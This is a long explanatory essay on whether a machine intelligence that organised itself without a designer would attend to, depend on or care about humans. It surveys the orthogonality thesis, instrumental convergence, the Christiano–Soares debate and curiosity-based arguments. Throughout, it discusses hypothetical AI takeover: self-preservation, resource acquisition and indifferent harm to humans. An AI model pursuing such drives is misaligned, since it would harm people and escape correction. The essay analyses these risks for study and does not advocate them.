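# Would machine intelligence that organised itself, with no central designer, take any interest in humans?

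## What the claim says and what "interest" can mean

A system self-organises when interactions among its parts produce order without an overall plan or controller. Flocks of birds, crystals and markets are the usual examples. Some writers hold that intelligence could arise in machines in the same way, as life once arose from chemistry, and that such an intelligence would have no reason to care about people. This differs from the more familiar worry about artificial intelligence (AI), in which a company gives a system a goal that turns out to be the wrong one, because nobody would have given a self-organised intelligence a goal.

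### Two statements of the idea

Caleb Scharf, in Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous?*, came to the subject from astrobiology, where researchers ask how often the universe produces intelligence. He doubted that engineers could build, step by step, a mind comparable to a human's. His alternative, which he said was not original, was to create general conditions "from which intelligence can emerge". He admitted that this sounds like throwing spare parts into a box and hoping for a bicycle. The internet seemed more promising to him because it increasingly contains algorithms whose purpose is to find structure in data, and these already exchange signals with one another and with phones, sensors and thermostats. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else knows whether a mind could emerge this way.

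Scharf discussed Stephen Hawking's conjecture that an AI might evolve much faster than living things do and end up consuming resources "without a care for the likes of us". He thought this was fair, but did not expect cruelty unless people built it in, and compared the havoc to a small child rearranging a sock drawer. He also acknowledged that such an AI might swamp the internet within fractions of a second and then stall because it could not build the structures it needs to last.

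The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already listed four routes to superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). On one of them, large computer networks "(and their associated users) may 'wake up'". The words in brackets are important because they make people part of what wakes up. Vinge thought human extinction possible, but he did not claim that the new intelligence would be indifferent to humans. He also wrote that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human, whose mind would still have "a kernel based on fang and talon". His paper therefore supports the possibility that such a mind could emerge, but not a particular view of what it would want. Scharf's essay addresses both questions, more tentatively than a short summary would suggest.

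### The three premises

In its strongest form the claim needs neither malice nor certainty. It rests on three premises:

1. Intelligence can arise in machines by self-organisation.
2. Nothing in such an origin produces concern for humans.
3. Where nothing has produced concern, indifference is what to expect.

Whether intelligence can arise this way is a factual question about computers, and the nearest precedent is the origin of life. The premise that such an intelligence would have no concern for humans is harder to support, because it covers every process that might count as self-organisation, and those processes differ. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that AI never had to evolve and so never acquired the survival instinct behind the impulse to dominate. If so, that reassurance doesn't apply to a machine intelligence that did evolve. Scharf expected the one he described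 to follow "its own evolutionary imperative", which designed AI is supposed to lack. Vinge's hope for a benign newcomer is limited in the same way, because he had in mind a creature that somebody builds. A mind that emerged from competition among programs would have a violent evolutionary history of its own.

Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) points out that evolving by selection does not by itself make AI systems selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures. Dogs and wolves both evolved, but under different pressures. Anyone defending the premise therefore has to say what the process would favour, and whether pleasing, using or ignoring humans would help a system to last.

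Concluding that a machine would be indifferent to humans because nothing made it care about them requires assuming that caring needs an explanation and indifference does not. The usual support for this assumption is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, a mind does not come to care about people simply by becoming more intelligent.

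### What self-organisation involves

Heylighen's *The Science of Self-Organization and Adaptivity* defines self-organisation as the spontaneous creation of a globally coherent pattern out of local interactions. One of its two basic examples is a pan of liquid heated from below. The liquid at the bottom warms, becomes lighter and tends to rise, while the cooler liquid at the surface tends to sink, and the two flows cannot pass through the same place at the same time. When the temperature difference is small, heat passes upwards through still liquid. Beyond a certain difference, the liquid begins to turn over in hexagonal cells or parallel rolls, rising on one side of each and sinking on the other. Each molecule affects only the few it collides with, yet anyone who knows which way the liquid moves at one point and how wide a roll is can predict the movement many rolls away.

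Physicists can calculate when the pattern will appear. They use the Rayleigh number,

Ra = gβΔT L³ / (νκ),

where g is gravity, β the liquid's thermal expansion, ΔT the difference in temperature between bottom and top, L the depth, ν the viscosity and κ the rate at which heat diffuses. In a layer between two rigid plates, cells form once Ra passes about 1,708. An experimenter who sets the heat and the depth thus decides whether there will be cells. Nobody decides which way a particular cell turns, and it can turn one way in one run and the other way in the next.

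"No designer" therefore means that nobody designed the pattern, though somebody may well have filled the pan and lit the stove. In Scharf's proposal, people likewise only create the conditions and don't design any intelligence that emerges. The cells last only while heat flows through the liquid.

Gershenson, Trianni and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Organization and Artificial Life*, concede that researchers have no single agreed definition of self-organisation. They apply the term where an observer sees a pattern that no central authority outside the components imposes. Gershenson (2024), in *Self-Organizing Systems*, treats self-organisation as a way of describing a system, useful for relating the behaviour of the parts to the behaviour of the whole. He borrows an example from the cybernetician Stafford Beer. Ice cream left in a warm room gains entropy, so a physicist could say that it is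 losing organisation, while someone waiting to eat it could say that it is approaching the right consistency. So even if it is reasonable to call the internet self-organising, that description does not establish whether it thinks or wants anything.

### What "fractal" adds

A fractal is a shape whose parts resemble the whole at smaller and smaller scales. Gershenson gives the branching of capillaries and neurons as biological examples. In fractal organisation, the same pattern of organisation recurs at several scales, as with cells in organs and organs in bodies. Hillis (2019), in *Emergences*, describes this kind of sequence when he asks how chemicals organised themselves into life and single cells into many-celled organisms, and how each new system supplies the parts for the next. The resemblance is looser than in geometry, since a liver does not look like a cell, but at each scale units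 interact and form a larger unit.

Applied to machines, the word also suggests that an intelligence could exist at a level above the individual programs, and conceivably above the individual people, as a body exists at a level above its cells.

Self-organisation does not by itself give a system a goal. In the sandpile model, a standard illustration in physics, grains fall on a pile until it is steep enough to slide, and avalanches of all sizes follow. The pile organises itself and its avalanches show the same statistical pattern across scales, but it has no goals. Even where the parts do have goals, the whole need not share them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, notes that group agents such as corporations may have motivational states distinct from those of their members. A network of programs that each served people well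 could still be indifferent to them as a whole, and a network could also be concerned for people when its individual programs were not. A repeated pattern of organisation is therefore poor evidence for either concern or indifference.

### Attention, stake and concern

Much of the disagreement over whether such an intelligence would take an interest in humans comes from the word "interest", which can mean three different things.

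| Sense | Meaning | What it could look like in a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The system gathers or uses information about humans | A network predicts when people will be online and routes data accordingly |
| Stake | What humans do affects whether the system persists or reaches its goals | A network stops when people stop supplying electricity |
| Concern | How humans fare matters to the system for its own sake | A system protects people even where this costs it something and gains it nothing |

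Three people with an interest in fish show how attention, a stake and concern differ. A fisheries scientist counts, measures and tags fish, and may cut one open to read its age from its ear bones. She gives fish far more attention than most people do, but her work goes equally well whether a particular fish thrives or dies. A fisherman has a stake in fish because his living depends on them. He may want the stock to be healthy, but only so that he can catch it, and he loses that reason if he takes a job ashore. Someone who keeps a goldfish as a pet gains almost nothing from it but is concerned enough to mind when it is ill, and may still know very little about fish.

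People often combine these three kinds of interest, and one can lead to another. A fisherman studies fish because he lives off them, and a scientist may grow fond of her subjects. But an argument that establishes one kind of interest does not establish the others.

Having a stake in something can mean standing to benefit from it or to be harmed by it. Trout farmers have a stake in trout and also in the herons that eat them, though this does not benefit the herons. A stake also does not require a mind. The convection cells in the pan last only while the cook leaves the heat on, so in the thinnest sense they have a stake in the cook, although they register nothing about her.

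Indifference means the absence of concern. An indifferent intelligence could still study humans closely, depend on them, or do them great harm in pursuit of something else. Hawking's conjecture is an example, since an AI could consume the resources people live on without having any view about the people. Convection cells and stones are also indifferent to humans by this definition, so the claim is informative only about a system that has goals or preferences of some kind and leaves humans out of them.

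### Where humans would stand

How likely each relation is depends on where humans are when the intelligence arises. They could be part of the system, part of the environment it depends on, or outside both.

Humans are outside when the system neither receives information about them nor relies on them for anything it can influence. A population of programs evolving in a sealed simulation comes close. The population depends on the people who own and power its machine, and they can end it by switching the machine off. But nothing inside the simulation represents this dependence, so the programs have no way to attend to people or be concerned about them.

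In Scharf's account of the internet, people are part of the intelligence's environment and, to some extent, part of the intelligence itself. He wrote that human minds are "superimposed" on the traffic between machines and nurse the flow of information. An intelligence that arose there would find human activity in almost everything it processed. Vinge's 1993 remark fully counts the users among the intelligence's parts. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a later talk, Vinge (2010) separated two routes that the 1993 remark had combined. "Computer Networks plus Humanity" includes people, and he hoped that on this path something like humanity could guide what followed. "Digital Gaia" is a fine-grained mesh of sensors, processors and devices, some of them embedded in human bodies. The intelligence there would belong to the mesh.

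Tomašev and colleagues describe a contemporary version, a "patchwork AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system that can do any task humans routinely do, and the patchwork is a network of narrower AI agents that can do this only collectively. People could be part of the network without being in charge of it. The agents would set the objectives and hire people as specialists for physical work or for skills the agents lack.

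If humans were a working part of such a system, it would have a stake in them, at least while it had no substitute, because it would work worse without them. But it would not necessarily care about them, just as a human body depends on its skin cells yet sheds them all day.

### How much people put into the real cases

Nobody has observed an intelligence that organised itself in a machine from nothing. The systems researchers can study differ in how much people supply beforehand, and those that need the least are also the least intelligent.

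Digital soups are populations of short random programs that run on and rewrite one another, and they need the least design. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), the experimenters supplied random programs, mutation and a bias that let successful problem-solvers interact more often. They left copying to arise by itself.

Heylighen counts neural networks as a practical application of self-organisation because no unit in them is in control. This fairly describes a network in operation, but in training, people choose the architecture, the data and the measure of error to be reduced. Gershenson and colleagues find no clear self-organisation in typical evolutionary algorithms because a central authority defines which individuals are fittest. By the same reasoning, a network trained to reduce one central measure of error is at best a partial case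 of self-organisation.

Language-model agents are programs in which a model trained on human text chooses actions and uses tools. Groups of them start with the most human influence, because every member brings human language and human instructions. The coordination among them may arise unplanned, and *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) tests this in groups of up to 256. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats "potentially emergent" coordination among many far more capable agents as a plausible path to superintelligence. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI could conceivably form without a central orchestrator, and warn that people might not recognise it at once.

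Neither the soup nor the agents support the claim without a further assumption. The soup best matches an origin without a designer, but its programs solve only linear, quadratic and cubic polynomials, so anyone who argues from it has to assume that motives would stay much the same as intelligence grew. The agents best match intelligence, but they are full of human material from the start. An argument based on them has to assume that this inheritance would wear off, or that it never amounted to concern.

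### The rival views

Four views compete with the expectation of indifference, though not all of them contradict it. The first is that an intelligence would be curious about humans, because it would seek out whatever it could learn most from, and humans are among the most complex things within reach. The second is that machines would go on needing people. Vinge gave a version of this view in 2010, when he wrote that later minds should welcome humans as "the all-purpose backup" against disasters. The third is that the intelligence would have an adverse interest in humans, because both would compete for the same energy, materials and control. The fourth and most radical is that the machine would have no interests at all, because only a thing that can perish and has to work to keep itself in existence has anything at stake.

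## The view that indifference is the default

Most people who argue that a machine intelligence would not care about humans have had designed AI in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, defend a more pessimistic version. They hold that intelligence does not determine what a mind wants, and that very few possible goals include human welfare. They conclude that a machine intelligence will probably lack such a goal unless somebody succeeds in giving it one, and that if it lacks one and is powerful, it will harm people by using up what they need to live.

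### The orthogonality thesis

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, at right angles (hence "orthogonal"), with nearly every point on the graph representing a possible agent. One such agent is highly intelligent and wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system would lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

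Bostrom answers the objection that a sufficiently clever mind would work out that it ought to care about people. His first reply comes from David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. But the thesis does not depend on Hume. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, a system could be superb at planning and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so prefers agony next Tuesday to mild discomfort on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning his week.

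The thesis is about which combinations are possible. Bostrom notes that it does not make any particular combination easy to produce, and it does not make any of them likely. Someone who expects indifference therefore needs a further argument.

### Harm without malice

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why indifference would be dangerous. Some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping one's present aims, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. The sand-counter would count more reliably with more sensors and energy. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had 32. Humans could get in its way, and Bostrom adds that they "certainly constitute physical resources". Yudkowsky similarly says that the AI would neither hate nor love people, but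 that they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

An indifferent system could harm people without touching them. Soares imagines one that surrounds the Sun with energy collectors, taking the light that plants and animals depend on. He does not think the abundance of energy elsewhere would protect the Earth. An indifferent system would use both the Sun and the biosphere as long as each yielded more energy than it took to collect.

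People sometimes object that humans are far more powerful than cows and have not killed them all. Soares answers that humans still lack a better way to get what cows provide, and that the number of cows might collapse once laboratories can grow meat cheaply. The number of horses fell dramatically after cars took over the work that had given humans a stake in them, and those that remain are kept because some people like horses. Soares uses this example to warn against relying on being useful, but it also shows humans keeping some members of a weaker species that they no longer need.

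How much harm an indifferent system would do depends on its power. Bostrom himself says that agents that lack easy ways to acquire resources, or that face equally strong competitors, may not find expansion worthwhile. A network that had just begun to organise itself could be in that position for a long time.

### What carries over when there is no designer

Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. If competent designers gave it a goal, it will pursue that goal. If it was copied from a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. And whatever it wants, it will probably seek things that are useful for most purposes, such as resources. A self-organised intelligence has no designers, and it has no human motives to inherit unless human material went into it. The third method still applies, because what is useful depends on the agent's situation rather than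 its maker. But it only works for an agent that has goals and plans, which some self-organised systems, such as sandpiles, do not have.

The orthogonality thesis also applies to machine intelligence that organised itself. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in three steps. The first is that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, which would be true whether or not anyone designed them. The second, that people who can build a human-level AI could build it with any goal, doesn't apply to an intelligence that nobody builds.

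Bostrom's examples apply poorly to a machine intelligence that nobody designed. He says it would be easier to create an AI that wants to calculate the decimals of pi than one with human-like values, but this is a claim about programming, and a process without programmers has no obvious way of producing that goal. He also contrasts AI with an intelligent alien, which would have evolved and could therefore be expected to care about things like food, energy, injury, predators and offspring. If it came from a social species, it might also be loyal to its group and resent free-riders. A machine intelligence that arose through competition among self-copying programs would resemble the alien more than the AI that calculates pi.

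### From few goals to improbable goals

The weakest step is from "few possible goals include human welfare" to "a goal that includes human welfare is improbable". It is valid only if the process that produces the mind is about equally likely to produce any possible goal, and self-organising processes favour some outcomes over others. Hardly any of the ways the molecules in a heated pan could move would form rolls, so counting the possible movements would suggest that rolls are improbable, yet they form once the pan is hot enough.

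The probability of concern is a sum over all the goals g that include it:

P(concern) = Σ P(g | origin)

Here P(g | origin) is the chance that a mind with that origin ends up with goal g. If few goals qualify, the sum has few terms, but those terms could still be large. Nor can we treat all goals as equally likely, because the list of possible goals is endless, and equal probabilities on an endless list cannot add up to one. Some goals must be likelier than others, and which ones are likelier depends only on the mind's origin.

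The counting argument is much stronger for programs in a sealed simulation than for an intelligence that emerges on the internet, because a system that regularly deals with humans may already have a short internal label for them. Suppose that a process writes goals in binary code and that each extra digit makes a goal half as likely. If a goal about humans has to describe them from scratch, and this takes 100 more digits than describing sand, the goal is about 10³⁰ times less likely than one about sand. If the system can use a label that takes only ten extra digits, the goal is about 1,000 times less likely, and a mind with thousands of goals might well have one that involves people, although it could be a goal to avoid or deceive them.

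Natural selection provides a better argument for expecting indifference. According to *The Selfish Machine*, the crucial question about a superhuman computer is whether it evolved through natural selection, because selection is brutally competitive and tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. Altruism evolves only under particular conditions, such as when the beneficiaries are relatives or return the favour. On this argument, a self-organised intelligence would want to persist and spread, and would care about humans only if caring had helped its ancestors or had accompanied another trait that did. The argument doesn't depend on any counting, but it does assume that humans could not return a favour.

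### Caring in the right way

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people would fare badly even if an AI did develop some concern for them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "Caring about us in the right way is a narrow target." An AI with a slight preference for free people getting what they want might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, even if they came to dislike them. Or it might count almost every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the small worms that outnumber all other animals.

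A mind's preferences also interfere with one another. People who want to preserve nature would probably still get rid of some parasites if they could, because they also dislike suffering. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would likewise want to change them in ways it considered improvements. An AI that cared slightly about humans would therefore not simply set aside a few resources for them to use as they like.

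Yudkowsky and Soares mean these cases as illustrations, and they expect that no such concern would arise at all. An AI that granted every reckless wish would not be indifferent, because it would want people to get what they asked for. The narrow-target argument is therefore a reason to fear what a slightly concerned machine would do, but it does not show how likely a machine is to be concerned.

### Christiano's reply

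Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, disputed that second point with Soares in a long written exchange. He doubted that an AI would care so little about people, one way or the other, that it would use them for their atoms. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

He argued that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, even powerless ones. He thought humanity would use much more than a millionth of its resources to protect the preferences of any weak agents that exist. Humans are also the only example of a highly intelligent mind, so he found it strange that Soares and Yudkowsky seemed around 90% confident that an AI would use less than a trillionth of its resources this way.

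Christiano argued that any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether it was going to be kind, whether or not the species was kind itself, so the human case is a fair sample, although a sample of one. One might otherwise suspect him of choosing kindness because humans happen to have it. A question about art would have that problem. We only thought of asking whether aliens like art because we like it, so our liking it is no reason to conclude that they probably do.

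Soares replied that "satisfying the preferences of weak agents" could mean many things, and doubted that humans do it even slightly. He wrote that he might pay five dollars for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if the same five dollars could help fish develop into creatures that understand friendship. He guessed that if humanity met a young alien civilisation, people would teach it about friendship instead of granting its wishes. An agent can therefore decline a favour that would take very few resources because it prefers another use for them.

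Christiano thought this made kindness sound much more delicate than it is, because most people who saw that a creature hated their help would try something else. After the exchange, Soares found it somewhat more plausible that an AI would alter existing humans to its taste instead of killing them. He said the argument might support a probability of at least one in 1,000 for this outcome.

Soares and Yudkowsky also argue that the human case should not count for much. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that other traits could have served the same purpose as kindness for our ancestors, and that the form kindness took depended on the details of their lives and brains. He and Yudkowsky suggest some of these details in *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, from If Anyone Builds It. Humans evolved in tribal groups, were not very good at deceiving one another, and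 did not know exactly who was related to whom. A creature that could deceive others perfectly and track kinship exactly might have helped only its relatives and partners.

Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from such lists. He argued that if kindness had a single odd cause, humans might well be unusual in having it, but if ten separate causes each contributed something, other species would probably have some causes of their own. It is harder to believe that humans got all of them and everyone else got none. This seems right if each cause adds some kindness by itself, but if kindness needs several causes together, a longer list makes it rarer.

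The two sides disagree about niceness, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines as giving the preferences of others some weight for their own sake, even when their values are quite different from one's own. He imagines a group of people whose main wish is to make paperclips. They obey the law, take nobody's property and fill their own garages with boxes of paperclips. Their neighbours may find this pointless, but they have no reason to fear it. The example shows that a mind could have inhuman goals and still leave people in peace. A mind that shared many human ideals could still be dangerous if it wanted to impose them everywhere. Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, would in theory replace human bodies with something that produced happiness more efficiently.

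This makes the target wider than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, because a machine could respect people's refusals without understanding what makes a good human life. It would still need some idea of who counts as an agent and what belongs to whom. Carlsmith admits that these questions are difficult, does not claim that most minds would reach the same answers, and leaves open whether AIs will be nice.

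### How much a little concern would buy

The dispute is partly about millionths and trillionths, and a trillionth of the Sun's output is about 19 times present human energy use. The Sun gives off about 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, so a trillionth of that is about 380 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts), while humanity uses about 20 terawatts.

The Earth's share of sunlight follows from geometry. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with an area of πR², where R is its radius of 6,371 kilometres. Sunlight spreads over a sphere with an area of 4πd², where d is the distance of 149.6 million kilometres. The share is therefore

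πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 ten-billionths. This comes to roughly 174,000 terawatts, some 450 times as much as a trillionth of the Sun's output.

| Share of the Sun's output | Power in terawatts | Compared with human energy use | Compared with sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillionth | 380 | 19 times | 1/450 |
| 4.5 ten-billionths | 174,000 | 8,700 times | equal |
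| One billionth | 380,000 | 19,000 times | 2.2 times |
| One millionth | 380 million | 19 million times | 2,200 times |

A person's body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 0.8 terawatts from food. Even if only 1% of the energy supplied ended up as food, 80 terawatts would be enough. An AI that used a trillionth of the Sun's output on humans could therefore feed all of them in lit and heated enclosures, but that share would not be enough to leave the forests and oceans their sunlight. Collectors placed between the Sun and the Earth might still warm the planet with their waste heat, but plants cannot grow on infrared radiation. To spare the biosphere, the AI would have to be willing to give up about 450 times as much sunlight. Christiano's view is similar. He did not think people would have to die at a billionth, but he agreed that at a trillionth their survival might take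 some strange form, such as a stored copy of a brain.

All this assumes the AI has only the Sun. The Milky Way shines as brightly as tens of billions of Suns, and a trillionth of that would be tens of millions of times the sunlight the Earth receives. But the AI would reach the Sun long before the rest of the galaxy, so it would have to spare the Earth while the Earth was still a noticeable part of what it had.

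A machine intelligence would not necessarily keep humans alive just because doing so took few of its resources. Yudkowsky compares the Earth's share of sunlight to 77 dollars out of a fortune of 170 billion, and observes that a man with such a fortune will not send a stranger 77 dollars merely because he would never miss them. He would have to want to. The comparison shows how little concern for people would be enough to keep them alive, but it does not change the probability that a machine would have that concern.

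### Without human training

Several of Christiano's reasons apply only to the kind of AI that companies make. Developers train it to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward it for behaving well towards its users. An intelligence that organised itself from random programs would have had none of this training, but one that emerged among language-model agents would have had much of it.

The human example holds up better, since nobody trained humans to be kind either. It may even be more relevant here than to trained AI. As Christiano summarised Yudkowsky's position, evolved aliens might have a 5% chance of being nice and trained AI practically none. If so, the chance for a machine intelligence that evolved should be closer to 5%. However, humans became kind while living among others who had wishes of their own and could help or hurt them. Programs that evolved among other programs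 might come to care about each other, but whether they would care about humans depends on whether they ever encountered any and recognised them as beings that want things. Christiano wrote that he had no idea under what conditions evolved life would be kind.

He also argued that a mind with many unrelated preferences has many chances to include a kind one. If there are n independent preferences and each has a probability p of being kind, the chance of at least one kind preference is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a trillion preferences and a probability of one in a trillion, the chance is about 63%. If p is a thousand times smaller, it drops to 0.1%. Nobody knows p, and an evolved mind's preferences would not be independent, because most would come from the same few needs of its ancestors.

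Christiano's last reason was that selection would hardly act against kindness that takes so few resources. This depends on how fast generations pass. Suppose two kinds of program are identical except that one spends a fraction c of its resources on humans and copies itself more slowly by the same fraction. The ratio of the kinder programs to the others halves every 0.69/c generations. If c is a millionth, that is about 690,000 generations, which would take humans some 17 million years. Programs that copied themselves once a second would take eight days. If c is a trillionth, the same programs would need about 22,000 years.

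Sparing the Earth might take more time than energy, though. Christiano accepted a rough estimate that it would delay an AI's expansion into space by about a month. An AI without rivals could easily accept that delay, but if many systems were competing, those that waited could lose resources to the others.

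## The view that curiosity would draw it to humans

An intelligence that did not care about people might still want to learn from them. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, has a precise theory of what such an intelligence would find interesting. Elon Musk has argued that curiosity would lead a superintelligent AI to keep humanity around, in which case people could survive even if the AI had no kindness.

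### Curiosity as compression

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) treats understanding something as being able to describe it briefly. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write down, but an observer who knows it can keep a shorter record of every falling apple, storing only what the law fails to predict.

His curious agent stores everything it observes and does. It spends part of its time looking for regularities that would let it store the same record in fewer bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. When it finds one, it receives a reward in proportion to the bits saved. It also learns to choose actions that it expects to bring more of these rewards, much as a scientist chooses experiments. In its simplest form the reward is

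r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h),

where h is the record so far, p_old and p_new are the agent's compression program before and after an improvement, and C is the number of bits each needs for the record. Both programs have to work on the same record, because a longer record takes more bits even if the agent has learned something in the meantime.

The agent therefore gets a reward only for shortening its description, not for already having a short one. It gets no reward in a dark room, where it can already predict everything it will see, or in front of a screen of white noise, which contains no pattern to find. Schmidhuber's first version, from 1990, rewarded errors in prediction, so such an agent could have watched the noise forever because its predictions would never stop being wrong. From 1991 he rewarded improvement in prediction instead.

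### A worked example

Suppose an agent watches a window across the street for six weeks and notes every hour whether the light is on, which gives 1,008 observations of one bit each. The tenant has her light on from six in the evening until midnight, except on Fridays, when she comes home at nine. She also breaks this routine in eight scattered hours, for reasons the agent cannot detect.

The agent first notices that the window is always dark between two and six in the morning. Five bits are enough to name an hour of the day, so this rule, which names two hours, takes ten bits and saves the agent from storing 168 separate hours. Next it finds the evening rule, which also takes ten bits and replaces the first. It then only has to list the 26 hours in which the rule fails, at ten bits each. Finally it notices the Friday pattern, which takes three bits for the day and five for the hour and removes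 18 hours from the list.

| What the agent has noticed | Bits needed for the record | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,008 | none |
| Dark from two to six in the morning | 850 | 158 |
| Lit from six in the evening until midnight | 270 | 580 |
| Lit only from nine on Fridays | 98 | 172 |
| Nothing further | 98 | 0 |

The reward rises, falls and stops, although the agent still knows almost nothing about the tenant, including where she goes on Fridays and whether she enjoys it. An agent that could also hear her conversations would have much more to learn, and one that was worse at finding patterns might have given up before it noticed the Friday pattern. Schmidhuber's measure of interest always depends on the observer. It also depends on what else the agent can observe, because it will leave something it could still learn about if it can learn more elsewhere for the same effort.

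### Whether a mind without a designer would be curious

Schmidhuber recommends that engineers build curiosity into agents, which would otherwise waste time discovering that exploration is useful. A self-organised intelligence has no engineers, but selection could give it a similar drive. Animals that investigate their surroundings sometimes find useful things they could not have foreseen, which is probably why curiosity evolved.

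A mind can also investigate things without enjoying it. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a mind could estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be. They say that even where nobody can calculate the value, as with digging up an odd patch of soil that might hide treasure, a mind could learn from past cases that looking into oddities is sometimes useful, and then do so whenever that took little effort. They think a superintelligence would most likely work this way, and that even one that started out curious might replace the feeling with the calculation.

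An AI that studied humans only because the information was useful could stop abruptly once it knew enough for its purposes, even if there was a lot left to discover. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a similar case, in which an AI that owns a billion galaxies wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and one galaxy trying out recipes, then use all the other galaxies to make the best one over and over.

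Either kind of mind would have reasons to study humans if it emerged on the internet, but not if it emerged in a sealed simulation.

### Life first, then other machines

In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, Schmidhuber predicts that life will continue to fascinate some AIs, at least until they understand it completely. He expects most AIs to be more interested in what robots and software life could do in space.

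His prediction about life follows from his formula. Living things are complicated but full of patterns, so a learner could earn rewards from them for a long time. Once it understood them, the rewards would stop because it would have nothing left to learn.

The prediction that most AIs will attend to other AIs is harder to derive from the formula. An AI that understood itself would learn nothing from an exact copy, so other AIs would hold its interest only if they differed from it and kept changing. Schmidhuber expects this because he imagines a great variety of AIs whose goals conflict and evolve quickly. Human bodies change much more slowly, so an AI could run out of things to learn about them while it was still learning from other AIs.

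In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview from the same year, he gave another reason. He said most beings are mostly interested in those similar to themselves, because they share goals and can therefore collaborate or compete. Politicians, for example, are interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs. He said superintelligent AIs will likewise be interested in one another and not so much in humans, just as humans pay little attention to ants.

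One argument is that an AI would watch humans closely for as long as they could help it or switch it off, even if it found them dull. In the same way, a politician watches a rival who might take her seat, even if she can predict everything he will say.

### Musk's version

When Musk introduced his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said a "maximally curious" AI would probably be the safest kind because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together are probably less interesting than humanity.

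He repeated the argument in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison. He said an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. If it eliminated humans, it would gain only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells and lose the information associated with humanity. He described this as "only probabilities". He also does not rely on curiosity alone, since he said he would tell xAI's model, Grok, not to forget to expand human consciousness, a reminder nobody could give to an intelligence that organised itself.

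Patel asked whether humans are the most interesting thing an AI could make from the available atoms. Musk had compared humans with rocks, but an AI could turn the Earth into something that was neither. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot would not be very interesting. This is a good argument against replacing people with more of what the AI already has, since a learner gains little from another copy. It is weaker if, as Patel pointed out, the AI can build a million different kinds of robot.

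Patel also doubted that a love of truth would make an AI good to people, because Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries while working for brutal governments. Musk replied that some of the physicists were trapped in those systems and did not believe in them. That may excuse those physicists, but it also means their research did not depend on how their governments treated people.

### What a curious AI could do instead

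Scott Alexander objected to Musk's plan within days, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then run simulations instead of keeping a real society. After a thousand years of studying human happiness, it might prefer to study intelligent lizards instead.

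Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that a system that wanted explanations would not need living subjects. In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from If Anyone Builds It, they suggest that such a system could build devices that produce complicated data from a simple "seed" and then reveal the seed. Yudkowsky raised this with Schmidhuber in 2009, after Schmidhuber gave a talk on his theory.

Suppose such a device turns a secret 100-bit number into a million bits that look random. At first the AI has to store all million. Then the device displays the secret number, and the AI can replace the million bits with that number and a short program that regenerates them. This saves nearly a million bits, about as many as the AI would save by watching 1,100 windows like the tenant's for six weeks. An ordinary computer could repeat this many times a second. This would seem like hollow curiosity to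 a human, but an AI that wanted only to save bits would have no reason to mind.

Schmidhuber's formula may avoid this problem. After a few of these devices, the AI's compression program would already encode how they worked, so it would shorten each new block of data as soon as the secret number entered the record. Because the formula compares the old and new programs on the same record, it would then show no improvement, and the reward would stop. But the AI could base every device on a different rule, and a computer can generate new rules much faster than a tenant changes her habits.

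In a 2017 essay for Scientific American, Schmidhuber wrote that humans will not play a significant role in the spread of intelligence through the cosmos, and that this is all right.

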